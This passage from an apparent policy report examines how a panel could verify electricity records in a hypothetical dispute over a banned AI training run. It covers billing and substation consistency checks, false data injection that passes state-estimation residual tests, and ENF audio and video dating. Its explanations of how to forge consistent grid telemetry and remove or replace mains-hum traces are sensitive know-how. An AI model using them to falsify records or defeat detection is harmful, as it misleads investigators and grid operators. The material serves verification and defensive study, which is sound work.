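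Settling who owed what took much longer. The Rumford mill's owner agreed in 2013 to pay a $10 million penalty and repay its profits, but it was bankrupt, so FERC's investigators accepted about $3 million in total (Troutman Energy Report's *Rumford Paper Company Settles Market Manipulation Investigation* (2013)). FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) approved a settlement with the Lincoln mill. The consultants held out until December 2020, when they agreed to pay $1.475 million over seven years (Portland Press Herald's *Long-running dispute over regional energy market settled* (2020)). A panel deciding whether to shut down a country's AI clusters could not wait twelve years, and it would probably lack the subpoena powers and sworn witnesses that FERC had.

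Staging the load in state A's file would be expensive, but a state could afford it. The Rumford mill bought roughly 1,650 to 2,200 MWh for its $120,000. At the same price per megawatt-hour, the 900 GWh in the 376 MW example would cost $49 million to $65 million, not counting the equipment to use it. State A would also need to control a large site inside state B, perhaps through a front company. None of the cases involved anything like this, so the scenario is only an inference from the mills' methods.

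Relabeling an existing load would be easier. State A could pick a large cryptocurrency mine that ran for three months and accuse its owner of training a model there. Measurements of grid frequency, regional balance and fuel would support the accusation, because the mine really did use the power. To refute the accusation, state B would have to show what the machines were, and it might have to let inspectors in.

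### Changing the database

Nobody in these cases altered a utility's database. They didn't need to, because they could make money from false statements or from accurate readings. A forger in an arms-control dispute might have more reason to try, because the utility's copy would then match the forger's file, and any export from the database would be authentic even though the data were false.

To change one customer's history in the utility's database, a forger would need a cooperative employee with editing rights or a way into the utility's network. The change might deceive someone who looks only at that database. But the meter and old backups may still hold the original readings, and bills already sent will not change.

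The payments in Maine show how several companies come to hold records of the same money. ISO New England paid the Rumford money to Constellation, which had enrolled the mill. Constellation kept 10 percent and passed 85 percent to the mill and 5 percent to the consultants. If an intruder had later changed a payment in the operator's records, it would not have matched the other three companies' accounts.

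A forger who added a load of several hundred megawatts to control-room data would have to make it agree with the flows on the lines that feed the site, and those readings pass through other substations. An intruder with enough access might choose false values that pass state estimation, the operator's check that its readings are consistent with each other. But the intruder couldn't change the telemetry held by neighboring operators without breaking into their systems too.

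State B could use the same access to hide a real run by deleting the run's load from the database. The panel should ask both sides for copies made before the accusation, preferably held by someone who had no reason to expect a dispute. If an entry has changed since a copy was made, whoever controlled the system when it changed should explain why.

### Records that new rules would create

Until recently, American regulators treated data centers mostly as ordinary customers, as POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026) explains. Few organizations besides the local utility had reason to keep detailed records about them. This may soon change, because regulators now worry about how large data centers affect the grid.

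In April 2026, the grid reliability body NERC proposed that owners of large computing sites should register with it. Its first draft covered sites of 20 MW or more connected at 60 kilovolts, with more than 1 MW of computing equipment (Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026)). By August, after a round of comments, NERC had raised the thresholds to 50 MW and 100 kilovolts. Wharton quotes that draft's definition of a site as one or more buildings with one or more points of connection to the grid, so an owner probably could not avoid registration by giving each building its own meter.

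FERC (2026) ordered NERC in July to submit its reliability standards and registration criteria by the end of the year. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported that the standards passed NERC's final ballot in October but still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM both sent proposals to FERC in November. Both were still proposals at the start of December, so no panel could yet rely on the registers they would create.

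PJM also proposed its own register in a November 16 filing. The register would list every load of 50 MW or more at a single location and record a baseline for each one's existing service, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days. The other regional operators have filed different rules, and, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), no single national approach is emerging.

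For a site the size of the 376 MW example, such registers would give a panel evidence dated before the accusation. NERC's planned standards would also require grid planners to specify the technical data they need to model these sites, including how a site behaves during a fault. If a forged log showed 376 MW at a site registered at 60 MW, state A would have to explain the difference. However, the registers would show little about how much power a site drew on a particular day and nothing about what it computed. NERC's draft definition covers AI training, AI services for users and cryptocurrency mining alike.

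Smaller training runs would not be covered. A site just under 50 MW could hold about 38,000 H100s, which at the speed used in the example could perform 1.3×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, thirteen times the 10^25 ceiling in one of the proposed agreements. If the 376 MW example were split among twenty 19 MW sites, each would fall below even the threshold in NERC's first draft.

Owners could also inflate the baselines in PJM's register. PJM would study any request for new or increased service, so an owner might exaggerate its current use so that it could expand later without a study. Nobody has reported this happening, but the incentive resembles the one in Maine. FERC's enforcement staff already monitor how data centers and cryptocurrency mines take part in power markets, and issued their first guidance on the subject on November 19 (Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance*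 (2026)).

Two other changes would affect the readings. NERC's *Level 3 Alert* (2026), issued in May, includes actions on fault recorders and other instruments for computing loads. Fault recorders capture voltage and current in fine detail around a disturbance, so they could supply the rapid measurements missing from state A's hourly file. Infobae reports that PJM's November filings would require data centers to stay connected during grid faults instead of switching to backup power. If the rule takes effect, a compliant site's log would often show no drop at the minute of a nearby fault, so a forger would no longer have to invent one.

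## Can a forged record be caught by its own inconsistencies?

The figures in an electricity record depend on one another, so a forger who changes one has to change others to match. The panel can therefore look for contradictions in state A's file before asking anyone else for data. Some of these checks need only the file and public facts, while others compare many readings from the same grid.

### Checking the bills and the log

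A large customer's bill usually shows the meter readings at the start and end of the period, the energy used, the peak demand and the charges. Energy times price, plus any charge for peak demand, should equal the total. The panel can recalculate the total if the utility publishes its prices, although a customer this large may have a private contract.

The meter's register is a running total of all the energy that has passed through it, like a car's odometer. Each bill must open with the reading that closed the previous one. A forger who inserts the 376 MW example into a genuine series of bills must also add about 900,000 MWh to every later reading. The real meter won't show that energy, so anyone who reads it today can see the difference, unless the meter has been replaced or its counter has passed its last digit and restarted from zero.

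Peak demand gives another check. Suppose state A's bill for April shows 270,720 MWh and a peak demand of 360 MW.

1. April has 720 hours, so the average load was 270,720 ÷ 720 = 376 MW.
2. An average cannot exceed the peak. At 360 MW around the clock, the site would have used only 259,200 MWh.
3. The bill therefore shows at least 11,520 MWh too much.

A forger could make this mistake by calculating the energy from the alleged run and copying the peak from another customer's bill. But the panel should first check the meter reading dates. At 360 MW, the site would use 270,720 MWh in 752 hours, so a 32-day billing period would remove the contradiction. Some utilities also count peak demand only during busy hours, which could explain a low peak. If the forger corrects the peak to exactly 376 MW, the load would have to be constant all month, which is implausible for a site with hundreds of thousands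 of chips.

Clock changes can expose an invented hourly log. Where clocks move forward in spring and back in autumn, a log in local time should skip an hour in spring, giving a 23-hour day, and repeat one in autumn, giving a 25-hour day. A 365-day year has 8,760 hourly rows either way, so counting the year's rows won't reveal a mistake. But on the 23-hour day, a steady 376 MW comes to 8,648 MWh rather than the usual 9,024. The panel has to know which clock the utility uses, because a log in universal time neither skips nor repeats an hour.

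The recorded load must also be one that the site's equipment can carry. Motors and transformers draw reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and their magnetic fields without doing any work. It still takes up capacity, so engineers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which cover both kinds of power. If the site draws 376 MW of ordinary power and 124 megavars of reactive power, its transformers must carry √(376² + 124²), or about 396 MVA. Two transformers rated at 150 MVA each could not carry that load for three months.

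A forger could also easily get reactive power wrong, by leaving it out or calculating it as a fixed share of the megawatts. In a real data center that share should drift, because cooling motors and computer power supplies draw different amounts of reactive power and their loads don't rise and fall together.

The panel can also check how closely the load follows the weather. Cooling and building losses would take about 46 MW of the 376 MW, by Epoch AI's multiplier of 1.14. If that part rose by a fifth on hot afternoons, the total would rise by about 9 MW, enough to show in hourly averages when the computing load is steady. The panel can compare the log with hourly temperatures published by weather stations, but a forger can use the same temperatures to invent a convincing log.

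The file's metadata may show when it was created and with what software. An export dated April from a program released that September would need explaining. But metadata is easy to edit, and an honest source who copied genuine figures into a new spreadsheet for safety would produce a file that looks just as odd.

All of these checks catch careless forgers, but a careful one can run them before handing over the file, so passing them adds little to state A's case.

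### Adding up a substation

A forger has to make the site's readings agree with more measurements when the panel compares them with others from the same grid. The power flowing through a substation's transformer must equal the total power on its feeders, the lines that carry it to customers, plus a small loss as heat.

Suppose the log shows 376 MW on the site's feeder and 30 MW and 20 MW on two others fed by the same transformer. With 2 MW of losses, the transformer should carry 428 MW. If its meter shows little more than 50 MW, the site's 376 MW did not come through it. Genuine records never add up exactly, but meter error cannot account for a gap of hundreds of megawatts.

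The panel should therefore ask state A for readings from the transformer and every feeder. If the site has its own substation, there may be only one feeder. It is then more useful to compare the substation's readings with those from the other end of the line that supplies it, where another company may own the meter.

### Fitting the whole grid at once

State estimation applies the same idea to an entire grid. The unknowns, called the state, are the voltages at the grid's buses, the points where lines meet. Much of the research uses a simplified version in which the only unknowns are voltage angles. The difference in angle between two buses measures how much later the alternating voltage peaks at one than at the other, and power flows toward the later one in proportion to that lag. An operator who knows all the angles can calculate every flow and load.

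The equation is z = Hx + e, where z is the list of meter readings, x is the state, and e is the meters' errors. H is a table of numbers that depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines.

There are more meters than unknowns, so normally no state fits every reading exactly. The operator chooses the estimate x̂ that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the readings and the fitted values, with more weight on accurate meters. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) gives the solution as x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz, where W contains the weights. The remaining difference, z − Hx̂, is the residual. A residual too large for ordinary meter error means at least one reading is bad.

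In a simple example, a grid has three buses: a power plant, a town and the accused site. Identical lines connect each pair. The town uses 150 MW and the site uses nothing. The two unknowns, x₁ and x₂, are the lags of the town and the site behind the plant, in units where a lag of 1 between two buses corresponds to a flow of 1 MW on the line between them. Each line has a meter, and so does the site's load. A forger changes only the site's load reading, from 0 to 376 MW.

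| Reading | Formula | True value (MW) | One reading altered | Best fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to town | x₁ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Plant to site | x₂ | 50 | 50 | 175 | −125 |
| Site to town | x₁ − x₂ | 50 | 50 | −75 | 125 |
| Site load | 2x₂ − x₁ | 0 | 376 | 251 | 125 |

A negative flow means power runs the other way. The calculation balances the false reading against the true ones, and its results differ from three of the four readings by 125 MW.

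If each meter's typical error is 1 MW, the squared residuals add up to about 47,000. Ordinary errors would push that sum above 6 only one time in twenty, so the operator's software would raise an alarm. To find the bad reading, the software divides each residual by the amount it would normally vary. The altered reading, the site load, has the largest result at about 217, compared with 154 for each of the two lines that meet there.

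Smaller alterations are harder to detect. With the same meters, the test would miss a false load of 3.8 MW, the size of the 10^25 run, in about half of all hours. It would hardly ever detect one of 0.4 MW, the size of a 10^24 run.

### A forgery that fits

The forger in the example changed too little. Suppose the forger instead sets all four meter readings to what they would have been if the site had used 376 MW. The plant would send 225 MW toward the town and 301 MW to the site, and 75 MW would flow on from the town to the site. These readings are consistent with each other, and the residual is the same as it was before the forgery.

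Liu and colleagues proved that this always works in the simplified model. If the list of changes to the readings, a, equals Hc for some list of numbers c, the estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c. The new residual is z + Hc − H(x̂ + c), which simplifies to the original residual, z − Hx̂. The residual shows only whether the readings fit some possible state of the grid, and a grid with a 376 MW training run is a possible state even if the run never happened.

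The number of readings a forger must change depends on which meters the forger can reach. Liu and colleagues showed that with m meters and n unknowns, control of any m − n + 1 meters, or three in the example, is enough to create some false state without changing the residual. The forger could leave the reading between plant and town at 100 MW and still report 376 MW for the site, but the records would then show the town receiving 100 MW and passing on 138 MW. A panel would find it odd that the town appeared to generate 38 MW.

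The researchers tried the method on the IEEE test grids, standard model networks with between 9 and 300 buses. The largest has 1,122 meters and 299 unknowns, so the formula gives 824 meters. A forger free to choose the meters needed only four in every grid. In these models, four readings depend on the angle of a bus at the end of a single line: the flow at each end of the line, the load at the bus, and the load at its neighbor. A data center with its own line could be in that position. But if the forger changes only those four readings, the neighbor must appear to use 376 MW less than it did, or to generate the missing power, so the panel should examine the neighbor's records too.

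The intruder Liu and colleagues describe has to know the grid's layout and alter readings before the control room uses them, and they consider both difficult. State A controls every number in its own file, so it could calculate them all from an imaginary load without breaking into anything. It would still need to know the grid well, but the layout may be less secret than operators hope. The researchers mention a mapping system that already covered every power plant, major substation and high-voltage line in North America.

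Real grids follow more complicated equations than the simplified model, so a forgery that fits the simple equations may not fit the full ones. This helps the panel somewhat. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) found that such forgeries kept triggering the full test until the forger knew at least half of the grid's layout. A forger with partial knowledge was easier to catch than one who changed a single reading, because the partly informed forger's changes were large and still did not fit.

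But a forger can use the full equations as well. When Hoque and colleagues did so, the test statistic averaged 43.6 both with and without the forgery, even though the forgery moved the estimated angle at one bus by four degrees. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, argue that any false readings that satisfy the power flow equations can pass, regardless of how the forger obtained them or how well the forger knows the grid.

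### Meters the forger cannot change

The test works again if the forger cannot alter certain readings. In the three-bus grid, suppose the meters on the plant's two lines are secure. Their readings of 100 MW and 50 MW determine both unknowns, so any false value for the site's load produces a residual. If only the line between the plant and the town were secure, the forger could still use the version in which the town generates 38 MW.

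*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* proves the general rule for the simplified model. The operator can rule out every consistent forgery only by securing a basic set of meters, which is just large enough to determine every unknown. Bi and Zhang (2013), in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks*, point out that this can mean several hundred meters in a large grid. They show that an operator who cares about only some of the unknowns can secure fewer meters, if those meters determine those unknowns by themselves.

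A panel interested in one site needs even fewer trustworthy meters. If a single line supplies the site, one such meter on that line would measure the disputed load directly.

Phasor measurement units (PMUs) could also serve as the secure instruments. A PMU measures the voltage angle at its bus and timestamps it using GPS, so each secure PMU removes one unknown from the forger's control. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) gives a quick method for choosing where to put them. PMUs are expensive to install widely, and a fake GPS signal can corrupt their timestamps (*A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks*, 2020). In *Data Attack Isolation in Power Networks Using Secure Voltage Magnitude Measurements* (2014), Sou, Sandberg and Johansson propose securing the voltage meters instead and using them to find which power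 readings someone has changed.

All of this work assumes that the operator is honest and the forger is an outsider. Bi and Zhang list guards, video monitoring and tamper-proof communications as ways to secure a meter. If the guards work for state B, they may keep out state A's hackers, but they don't protect the panel from forgery by state B. In this dispute, a meter is secure only if neither state can alter it.

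### What newer tests can catch

Other tests look for false readings that satisfy the equations. Hoque and colleagues compared two that rely on the grid's past behavior. The first predicts each new state from the recent trend and raises an alarm when the errors accumulate. A forger can avoid it by introducing the false values slowly. The second learns from past estimates how loads across the grid tend to rise and fall together, then measures how far a new estimate departs from those patterns. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) instead uses the grid's layout, with rules that link the flows around each closed loop of lines. In simulations on grids of 14 to 118 buses, adding these rules separated false readings from normal ones better than methods based on data alone.

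*Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) describes a flaw in readings that neural networks generate from historical data. The networks learn how the grid behaves but not the random errors of its meters, so their readings fit the grid's equations too well. On the 118-bus grid, the usual measure of the residual, the mismatch between readings and equations, had a median of about 355 for normal readings and between 8 and 16 for generated ones. The standard test looks only for large residuals, so it caught at most 5% of the forgeries. Adding an alarm for very small residuals caught most of them.

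| Test | Grid | Forged readings | Caught | False alarms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard residual | 14-bus | Altered without regard to the equations | 99% | 6% | Hoque and colleagues |
| Standard residual | 14-bus | Consistent | 7% | 6% | Hoque and colleagues |
| Recent trend | 14-bus | Consistent, introduced very slowly | 10% | 4.5% | Hoque and colleagues |
| Familiar combinations | 14-bus | Consistent, introduced very slowly | 100% | 5.3% | Hoque and colleagues |
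| Recent trend | 118-bus | Consistent, introduced very slowly | 14% | 6.7% | Hoque and colleagues |
| Familiar combinations | 118-bus | Consistent, introduced very slowly | 48% | 1.1% | Hoque and colleagues |
| Residual too large or too small | 14-bus | Generated by neural networks | 89–93% | 4.0% | Liu, Wu and Liu |
| Residual too large or too small | 118-bus | Generated by neural networks | 99% | 4.1% | Liu, Wu and Liu |

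The percentages come from simulations of different forgeries, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The slow forgeries shifted one angle by 0.02 degrees per step. When the shift was at least 0.05 degrees per step, the test of familiar combinations caught every forgery on both grids.

In this dispute, that test could flag a genuine record, because a new data center drawing 376 MW would itself change the familiar combinations. The simulations did not cover this case. The test also needs reliable past data from the same grid to learn from, which state B's operator would probably have to supply.

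Searching for readings that are too clean suits an invented log better, because the panel only needs to know how large the meters' errors normally are. But detection fell to between 70% and 88% when the simulated errors did not follow the usual bell curve or were linked between meters. The researchers did not test forgers who know about the method, who could presumably add random errors of a realistic size.

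### When one party controlled every meter

According to figures from Hoque and colleagues, a genuine set of readings passes the standard test 94% of the time, and a consistent forgery passes 93%. A pass makes a careless forgery very unlikely, but it barely helps the panel tell a consistent forgery from a genuine record.

Failing a consistency check is stronger evidence than passing one, but the panel still has to rule out a broken meter, a copying mistake or an outdated map of the grid. The panel could also ask state A for readings it did not choose to include, such as those from neighboring substations at randomly chosen hours. A forger would have to invent these too and make them consistent with the rest of the record. But an honest source may have copied only one substation's log, so a refusal would be weak evidence of forgery.

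State B could delete a real run from its utility's database and produce consistent records just as easily. If each state submits a complete and consistent set of readings, one with the load and one without it, the equations cannot show which set is true.

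## What can electrical network frequency analysis prove about a recording or a log?

When each state submits a complete and consistent set of readings, the panel needs a measurement that neither state controls. Grid frequency is a good candidate because it varies slightly over time, the variations are nearly the same at every socket on a synchronous grid, and many people record them. Electrical network frequency (ENF) analysis compares the variations in a recording or log with a dated record of the grid's frequency. It can show when and on which grid the recording was made, but not how much power a site drew.

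### How the grid leaves a trace in sound and pictures

Alternating current makes some electrical components vibrate slightly. The vibration produces a faint hum at the grid's frequency and at multiples of it, called harmonics (Heaton 2022, *How to date a recording using background electrical noise*). On a 50 Hz grid, the harmonics are at 100 Hz, 150 Hz and so on. Microphones pick up the hum. Battery-powered recorders can pick it up too, because nearby wiring induces it in their circuits.

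Video can capture the same variations. Mains lighting brightens and dims twice each cycle, so on a 50 Hz grid it flickers 100 times a second. A camera that takes 25 frames a second is too slow to follow this. But many cameras expose each frame one row at a time, so the flicker leaves faint bands across the rows. In *"Seeing" ENF*, Garg, Varna and Wu used video cameras to capture the grid's variations from fluorescent lights.

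Phasor measurement units (PMUs), grid sensors that time-stamp their readings, measure frequency directly, so an analyst can compare their logs with a reference without first extracting a hum.

### From a hum to a date

An analyst who wants to date an audio recording takes four steps.

1. The analyst discards unnecessary detail. A phone samples sound 44,100 times a second, but about 300 samples a second are enough for a 50 Hz hum.
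2. A filter removes everything outside a narrow band, such as 49.8 to 50.2 Hz. If the recorder has suppressed low sounds, the analyst can use a harmonic, but speech interferes more there. A typical man's voice covers roughly 85 to 155 Hz.
3. Software divides the remaining sound into short, overlapping windows and estimates the frequency of the hum in each. Chuang, Garg and Wu (2012), in *How Secure are Power Network Signature Based Time Stamps?*, used 16-second windows that each began eight seconds after the previous one.
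4. The software slides the resulting series along the reference record and measures the fit at every possible starting point.

There are two common measures of fit. Let x₁ to x_N be the frequencies from the recording and r the reference. The mean squared difference at starting point k is

D(k) = (1/N) Σ (xₙ − rₙ₊ₖ)²

and the best match is the starting point with the smallest D. The other measure is the correlation coefficient,

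ρ(k) = Σ (xₙ − x̄)(rₙ₊ₖ − r̄ₖ) / √[Σ (xₙ − x̄)² × Σ (rₙ₊ₖ − r̄ₖ)²]

where x̄ and r̄ₖ are the averages of the two stretches under comparison. It equals 1 when the two series rise and fall exactly together, and is near 0 when they are unrelated.

For example, suppose a very short recording gives frequencies of 50.013, 50.009, 50.011 and 50.018 Hz, which are 13, 9, 11 and 18 millihertz (mHz) above 50 Hz. The reference values for that period, on the same scale, are 20, 16, 12, 10, 12, 17, 22 and 19.

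| Starting point in the reference | Reference values (mHz above 50 Hz) | Mean squared difference | Correlation | Mean squared difference if the recorder reads 5 mHz high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st value | 20, 16, 12, 10 | 40.75 | −0.46 | 48.25 |
| 2nd value | 16, 12, 10, 12 | 13.75 | 0.15 | 41.25 |
| 3rd value | 12, 10, 12, 17 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 26.00 |
| 4th value | 10, 12, 17, 22 | 17.50 | 0.69 | 17.50 |
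| 5th value | 12, 17, 22, 19 | 46.75 | 0.01 | 24.25 |

The third starting point is the best match on both measures. The last column shows the effect of a recorder clock that runs slow by one part in 10,000, which makes a 50 Hz hum appear to be at 50.005 Hz. The smallest difference is then at the fourth starting point, which is wrong. The correlations do not change, because adding 5 mHz to every reading does not alter the rises and falls.

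Such errors are common enough that *Feasibility of using Electrical Network Frequency fluctuations* (El Gemayel, 2013) lists a separate frequency bias for each recorder used. *Application of power system frequency for digital audio authentication* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2012) describes a method that corrects the recorder's clock error in repeated passes while searching for the match. The reference data came from FNET, the University of Tennessee's network of frequency recorders across North America.

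Clock error may also explain why specialists disagree about the two measures. Huijbregtse and Geradts (2009), in *Using the ENF criterion for determining the time of recording*, recommend correlation as more robust. Grigoras and Smith (2013), in *Electric Network Frequency (ENF) Database Validation for Digital Media Authenticity*, found that the squared difference was better at separating the right time from wrong ones. But they were comparing reference databases with each other, so their test did not involve the clock error of a cheap recorder. They advise examiners to use both measures, two databases and at least two ways of extracting the frequency.

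### Who keeps the reference records

The method comes from Catalin Grigoras, who worked at the Romanian Ministry of Justice. His paper *Digital audio recording analysis* describes a case in which he used it to examine an audio file from a secret surveillance system. Alan Cooper of London's Metropolitan Police showed that it also worked on the British grid. By 2010, according to The Register's *Met lab claims 'biggest breakthrough since Watergate'*, the force's laboratory had logged the grid's frequency every one and a half seconds for five years but had used the method in only about five cases. One was a murder trial in which the defense suggested that a witness had concocted a recording.

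In a 2012 trial at Croydon Crown Court, three men accused of selling guns claimed that the police had spliced together a recording of the deal. Cooper matched the recording's hum to the grid's frequency readings for the alleged time and showed that the hum was continuous. The court convicted all three. A splice usually shows up as a jump in frequency. When El Gemayel altered 30 seconds of a 15-minute recording at about the five-minute mark, the frequency jumped there.

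Courts still have limited experience with the method. Heaton looked for practical uses of it in 2022 and found only the Croydon trial.

A reference record is cheap to make. Zjalic's *The Future Of ENF Systems* describes a recorder built around a hobbyist's computer that plugs into a wall socket and uses about $3 of electricity a year. In a British test, its readings correlated at 0.99 with those of a full-sized system more than 100 miles away.

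Wyton and Rehman (2026), in *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI*, note that Britain and continental Europe have public grid frequency records, while access to American records is restricted and China publishes none. If state B publishes none either, the panel needs somebody who was recording its grid on the dates in question. An embassy could do this from an ordinary socket, but only if it started before the dispute. A body set up to monitor an AI agreement could run recorders on every member's grid from the first day, though none of the proposals discussed earlier includes this.

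The panel also has to trust the reference data. SWGDE's *Electric Network Frequency Discussion Paper* (2014), from the American Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence, raises the question of how to validate a laboratory's own database and suggests that a central authority could maintain one. State B's grid operator should not be the only source of reference data, since it could alter its frequency archive as easily as its load data. If two independent parties each recorded the frequency of the same grid, comparing their records would expose a change to either one.

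### How long a recording has to be

*Reliability of Power System Frequency on Times-Stamping Digital Recordings* (2020) treats time-stamping a recording as finding a short random sequence inside a long one, so the reliability of the time stamp depends on whether the match is unique and correct. With the windows that Chuang and colleagues used, a ten-minute recording gives 74 frequency values and a one-minute recording gives six. A year of reference data at the same spacing has about 3.9 million points where a match could start. Six values could easily fit the data at some of those points by coincidence, especially since frequency changes slowly, which makes each value similar to the one before.

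Grigoras and Smith tested this on 18 months of data from the western United States grid, comparing segments of one to ten minutes with all the others in the period. Every ten-minute segment correlated much better with its own time than with any other. Huijbregtse and Geradts focused on recordings shorter than ten minutes because the method has inherent limits at those lengths.

State A has to say when its source made the recording, so the panel can search only five minutes on either side of that time. This leaves about 75 possible starting points, instead of millions for an undated recording, and makes a coincidental match far less likely. However, SWGDE warns that frequency has daily and weekly patterns, so one noon recording may resemble another. The software also returns a best match even if the recording contains no hum or comes from a grid that is not in the database. An examiner therefore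 has to decide in advance how close a match must be to count, and SWGDE recommends blind tests on recordings whose origin is known.

Wyton and Rehman often could not recover a usable trace from a recording. Their best technique succeeded on 38% of the audio recordings in one collection, compared with 10% for the standard technique. When they had a usable trace, they could separate true recording times from false ones perfectly. Across all 40 recordings in the test, usable or not, the score for this task fell to 0.774, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a usable trace, they could also find an unknown time to within about a second, but they searched only 24 hours of reference data, which is much easier than searching 18 months.

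The absence of mains hum or flicker is weak evidence about whether a recording is genuine. Professional audio equipment rejects hum, daylight has no mains flicker, and compression by video-sharing platforms weakens any trace in the original.

### When the flicker comes from the camera

The presence of mains flicker also does not show that a video is real. Wyton and Rehman expected AI-generated video to lack this flicker, but found it was as strong as in real footage. *Frame Rate, Not the Grid* (Wyton and Rehman, 2026) reports a separate test of 804 clips, in which flicker strength separated real from generated clips with a score of 0.509, no better than guessing.

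They traced the problem to the camera's frame rate. Small changes in brightness from one frame to the next create signals at every multiple of that rate. At 25 frames a second, the fourth multiple is 100 Hz, which looks like the flicker of a 50 Hz grid. At 24 or 30 frames a second, a multiple lands on 120 Hz and looks like the flicker of a 60 Hz grid. In all 346 clips at common frame rates, the apparent grid frequency followed the frame rate.

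Suppose state A submits a 20-second video of server racks, filmed at 25 frames a second, and argues that its 100 Hz flicker places the racks on state B's 50 Hz grid. The camera would probably have given the same result anywhere. A longer video is more useful because real mains flicker drifts with the grid's frequency, while the camera's own signal stays fixed to its clock. If the video has sound, an examiner can also compare the hum with the flicker. Wyton and Rehman found a correlation of 0.80 between the two in one genuine recording.

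### What the panel could test in state A's file

Most electricity records cannot be tested in this way because they contain no frequency data.

| Item | Frequency information | Use to the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Audio or video from the data hall | Hum or flicker, if the device captured it | Can test the date and grid, preferably with ten minutes or more |
| Waveform file from a power-quality recorder | The exact shape of the voltage | Depends on length |
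| PMU log | Many direct measurements a second | The best material for a match |
| Control-room log | Sometimes a frequency column, every few seconds | Good if the column is there |
| 15-minute or hourly load table | None | Cannot be tested |
| Monthly bill | None | Cannot be tested |

Power-quality recorders capture voltage and current in fine detail, often for only a moment around a disturbance. A file of ten cycles on a 50 Hz grid lasts a fifth of a second and yields one frequency value. The grid may pass through that value hundreds of times a day, so the file cannot establish a date, though it can rule one out. If the file shows 50.03 Hz and the reference for that second shows 49.96 Hz, then the file, its clock or the reference is wrong.

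In state A's file, only the extract from the regional operator's log could have frequency data. If the log records frequency every four seconds, one hour contains 900 values, far more than an analyst gets from ten minutes of audio. The panel should find out whether the original log had a frequency column and, if so, why the extract leaves it out. The source may have copied only the load columns. But a forger who invented the log would have a reason to omit frequency, since it is the easiest column for outsiders to check.

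State A might later add a recording from inside the building. A match would support the claim that somebody made the recording at that time on that grid. It would not show that the servers in it were training a model, or even that they were switched on.

### Why a match doesn't establish the load or the site

A socket next to an idle warehouse carries almost the same frequency as one next to a 376 MW data center. Even when a PMU log contains both frequency and power, a match confirms only the frequency. A forger could take a genuine log from the right substation and raise the power from 5 MW to 376 MW without changing the frequency column, and the log would still match the reference. Detecting the change would require power measurements from neighboring lines, as in the checks described earlier.

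A match also leaves a very large area where the recording could have been made. On the continental European grid, it could not distinguish a recording made in Portugal from one made in Poland. If the two states in this dispute share a synchronous grid, state A could film racks in one of its own data centers on the right day and get a genuine trace that matches.

Very clean data can also narrow down a location within a grid. For *Feasibility Study on Intra-Grid Location Estimation Using Power ENF Signals*, Garg, Hajj-Ahmad and Wu (2021) recorded the mains for ten hours in Princeton, College Park and Atlanta, all on the eastern United States grid. The three traces looked the same until the researchers removed the slow variations and found small, rapid differences. These differences arise because a change in load takes time to spread. Large disturbances cross that grid at about 500 miles a second.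 The closer two cities were, the better their rapid variations correlated.

Using this relationship and 15 minutes of data, they estimated the distance between Princeton and Atlanta with an average error of about 24 miles. Conditions were favorable because the three cities lie almost on a straight line. After they added Raleigh and Champaign, the simple relationship between correlation and distance no longer held, and they could only narrow down the region where a recording was made.

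Ordinary audio is too noisy to show which part of a grid it came from. Garg and colleagues found that the frequency signal has to be at least 100 times as strong as the noise. In one audio recording it was about 30 times as strong with 16-second windows and eight times with 8-second windows. The method works best with one-second windows, where the ratio for audio is even lower. A PMU log might be clean enough. If it were, and if independent recorders nearby were running at the time, the panel could check roughly which part of the grid the log came from, but it could not tell the accused site from a factory ten miles away.

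### Can somebody forge the trace?

Chuang and colleagues showed in 2012 that ENF signals can be forged. In ten-minute audio recordings, they removed the original hum without listeners noticing any loss of quality. In one example, the correlation with the true grid record fell from 0.86 to −0.10. They also replaced the hum with a trace from another time, so a simple test would give the wrong date. These results contradict a passing claim in *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, an August 2026 paper on a different problem, that ENF signals are "virtually impossible to forge".

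An examiner may be able to detect an inserted hum by comparing its harmonics. A genuine hum usually appears at several harmonics that drift together. In one genuine recording, the traces at 60 Hz and 180 Hz had a correlation of 0.66, while traces taken from two different recordings averaged 0.02. An inserted hum may also fail to blend with the sound around it. If the examiner has another recording from the same equipment, or can recreate the conditions, they can also compare the hum's statistical properties.

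A skilled forger can respond to each of these checks, but doing so often weakens the forgery in other ways. When Chuang and colleagues adjusted an inserted hum to make it blend in better, its correlation with the trace they were trying to plant fell from nearly 1 to about 0.6. The adjustment also left the hum consistently stronger than in genuine recordings. They expected examiners and forgers to keep improving in response to each other, and modeled this as a game between two sides with limited resources.

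Inventing a log is easier than altering audio, because the forger doesn't have to blend anything into an original sound. The forger only has to fill a column with frequency readings, and second-by-second readings are available for many grids. SWGDE considered whether laboratories should restrict access to their reference data to prevent forgers from copying it, but wondered whether this would help, since anyone can record the frequency from a wall socket.

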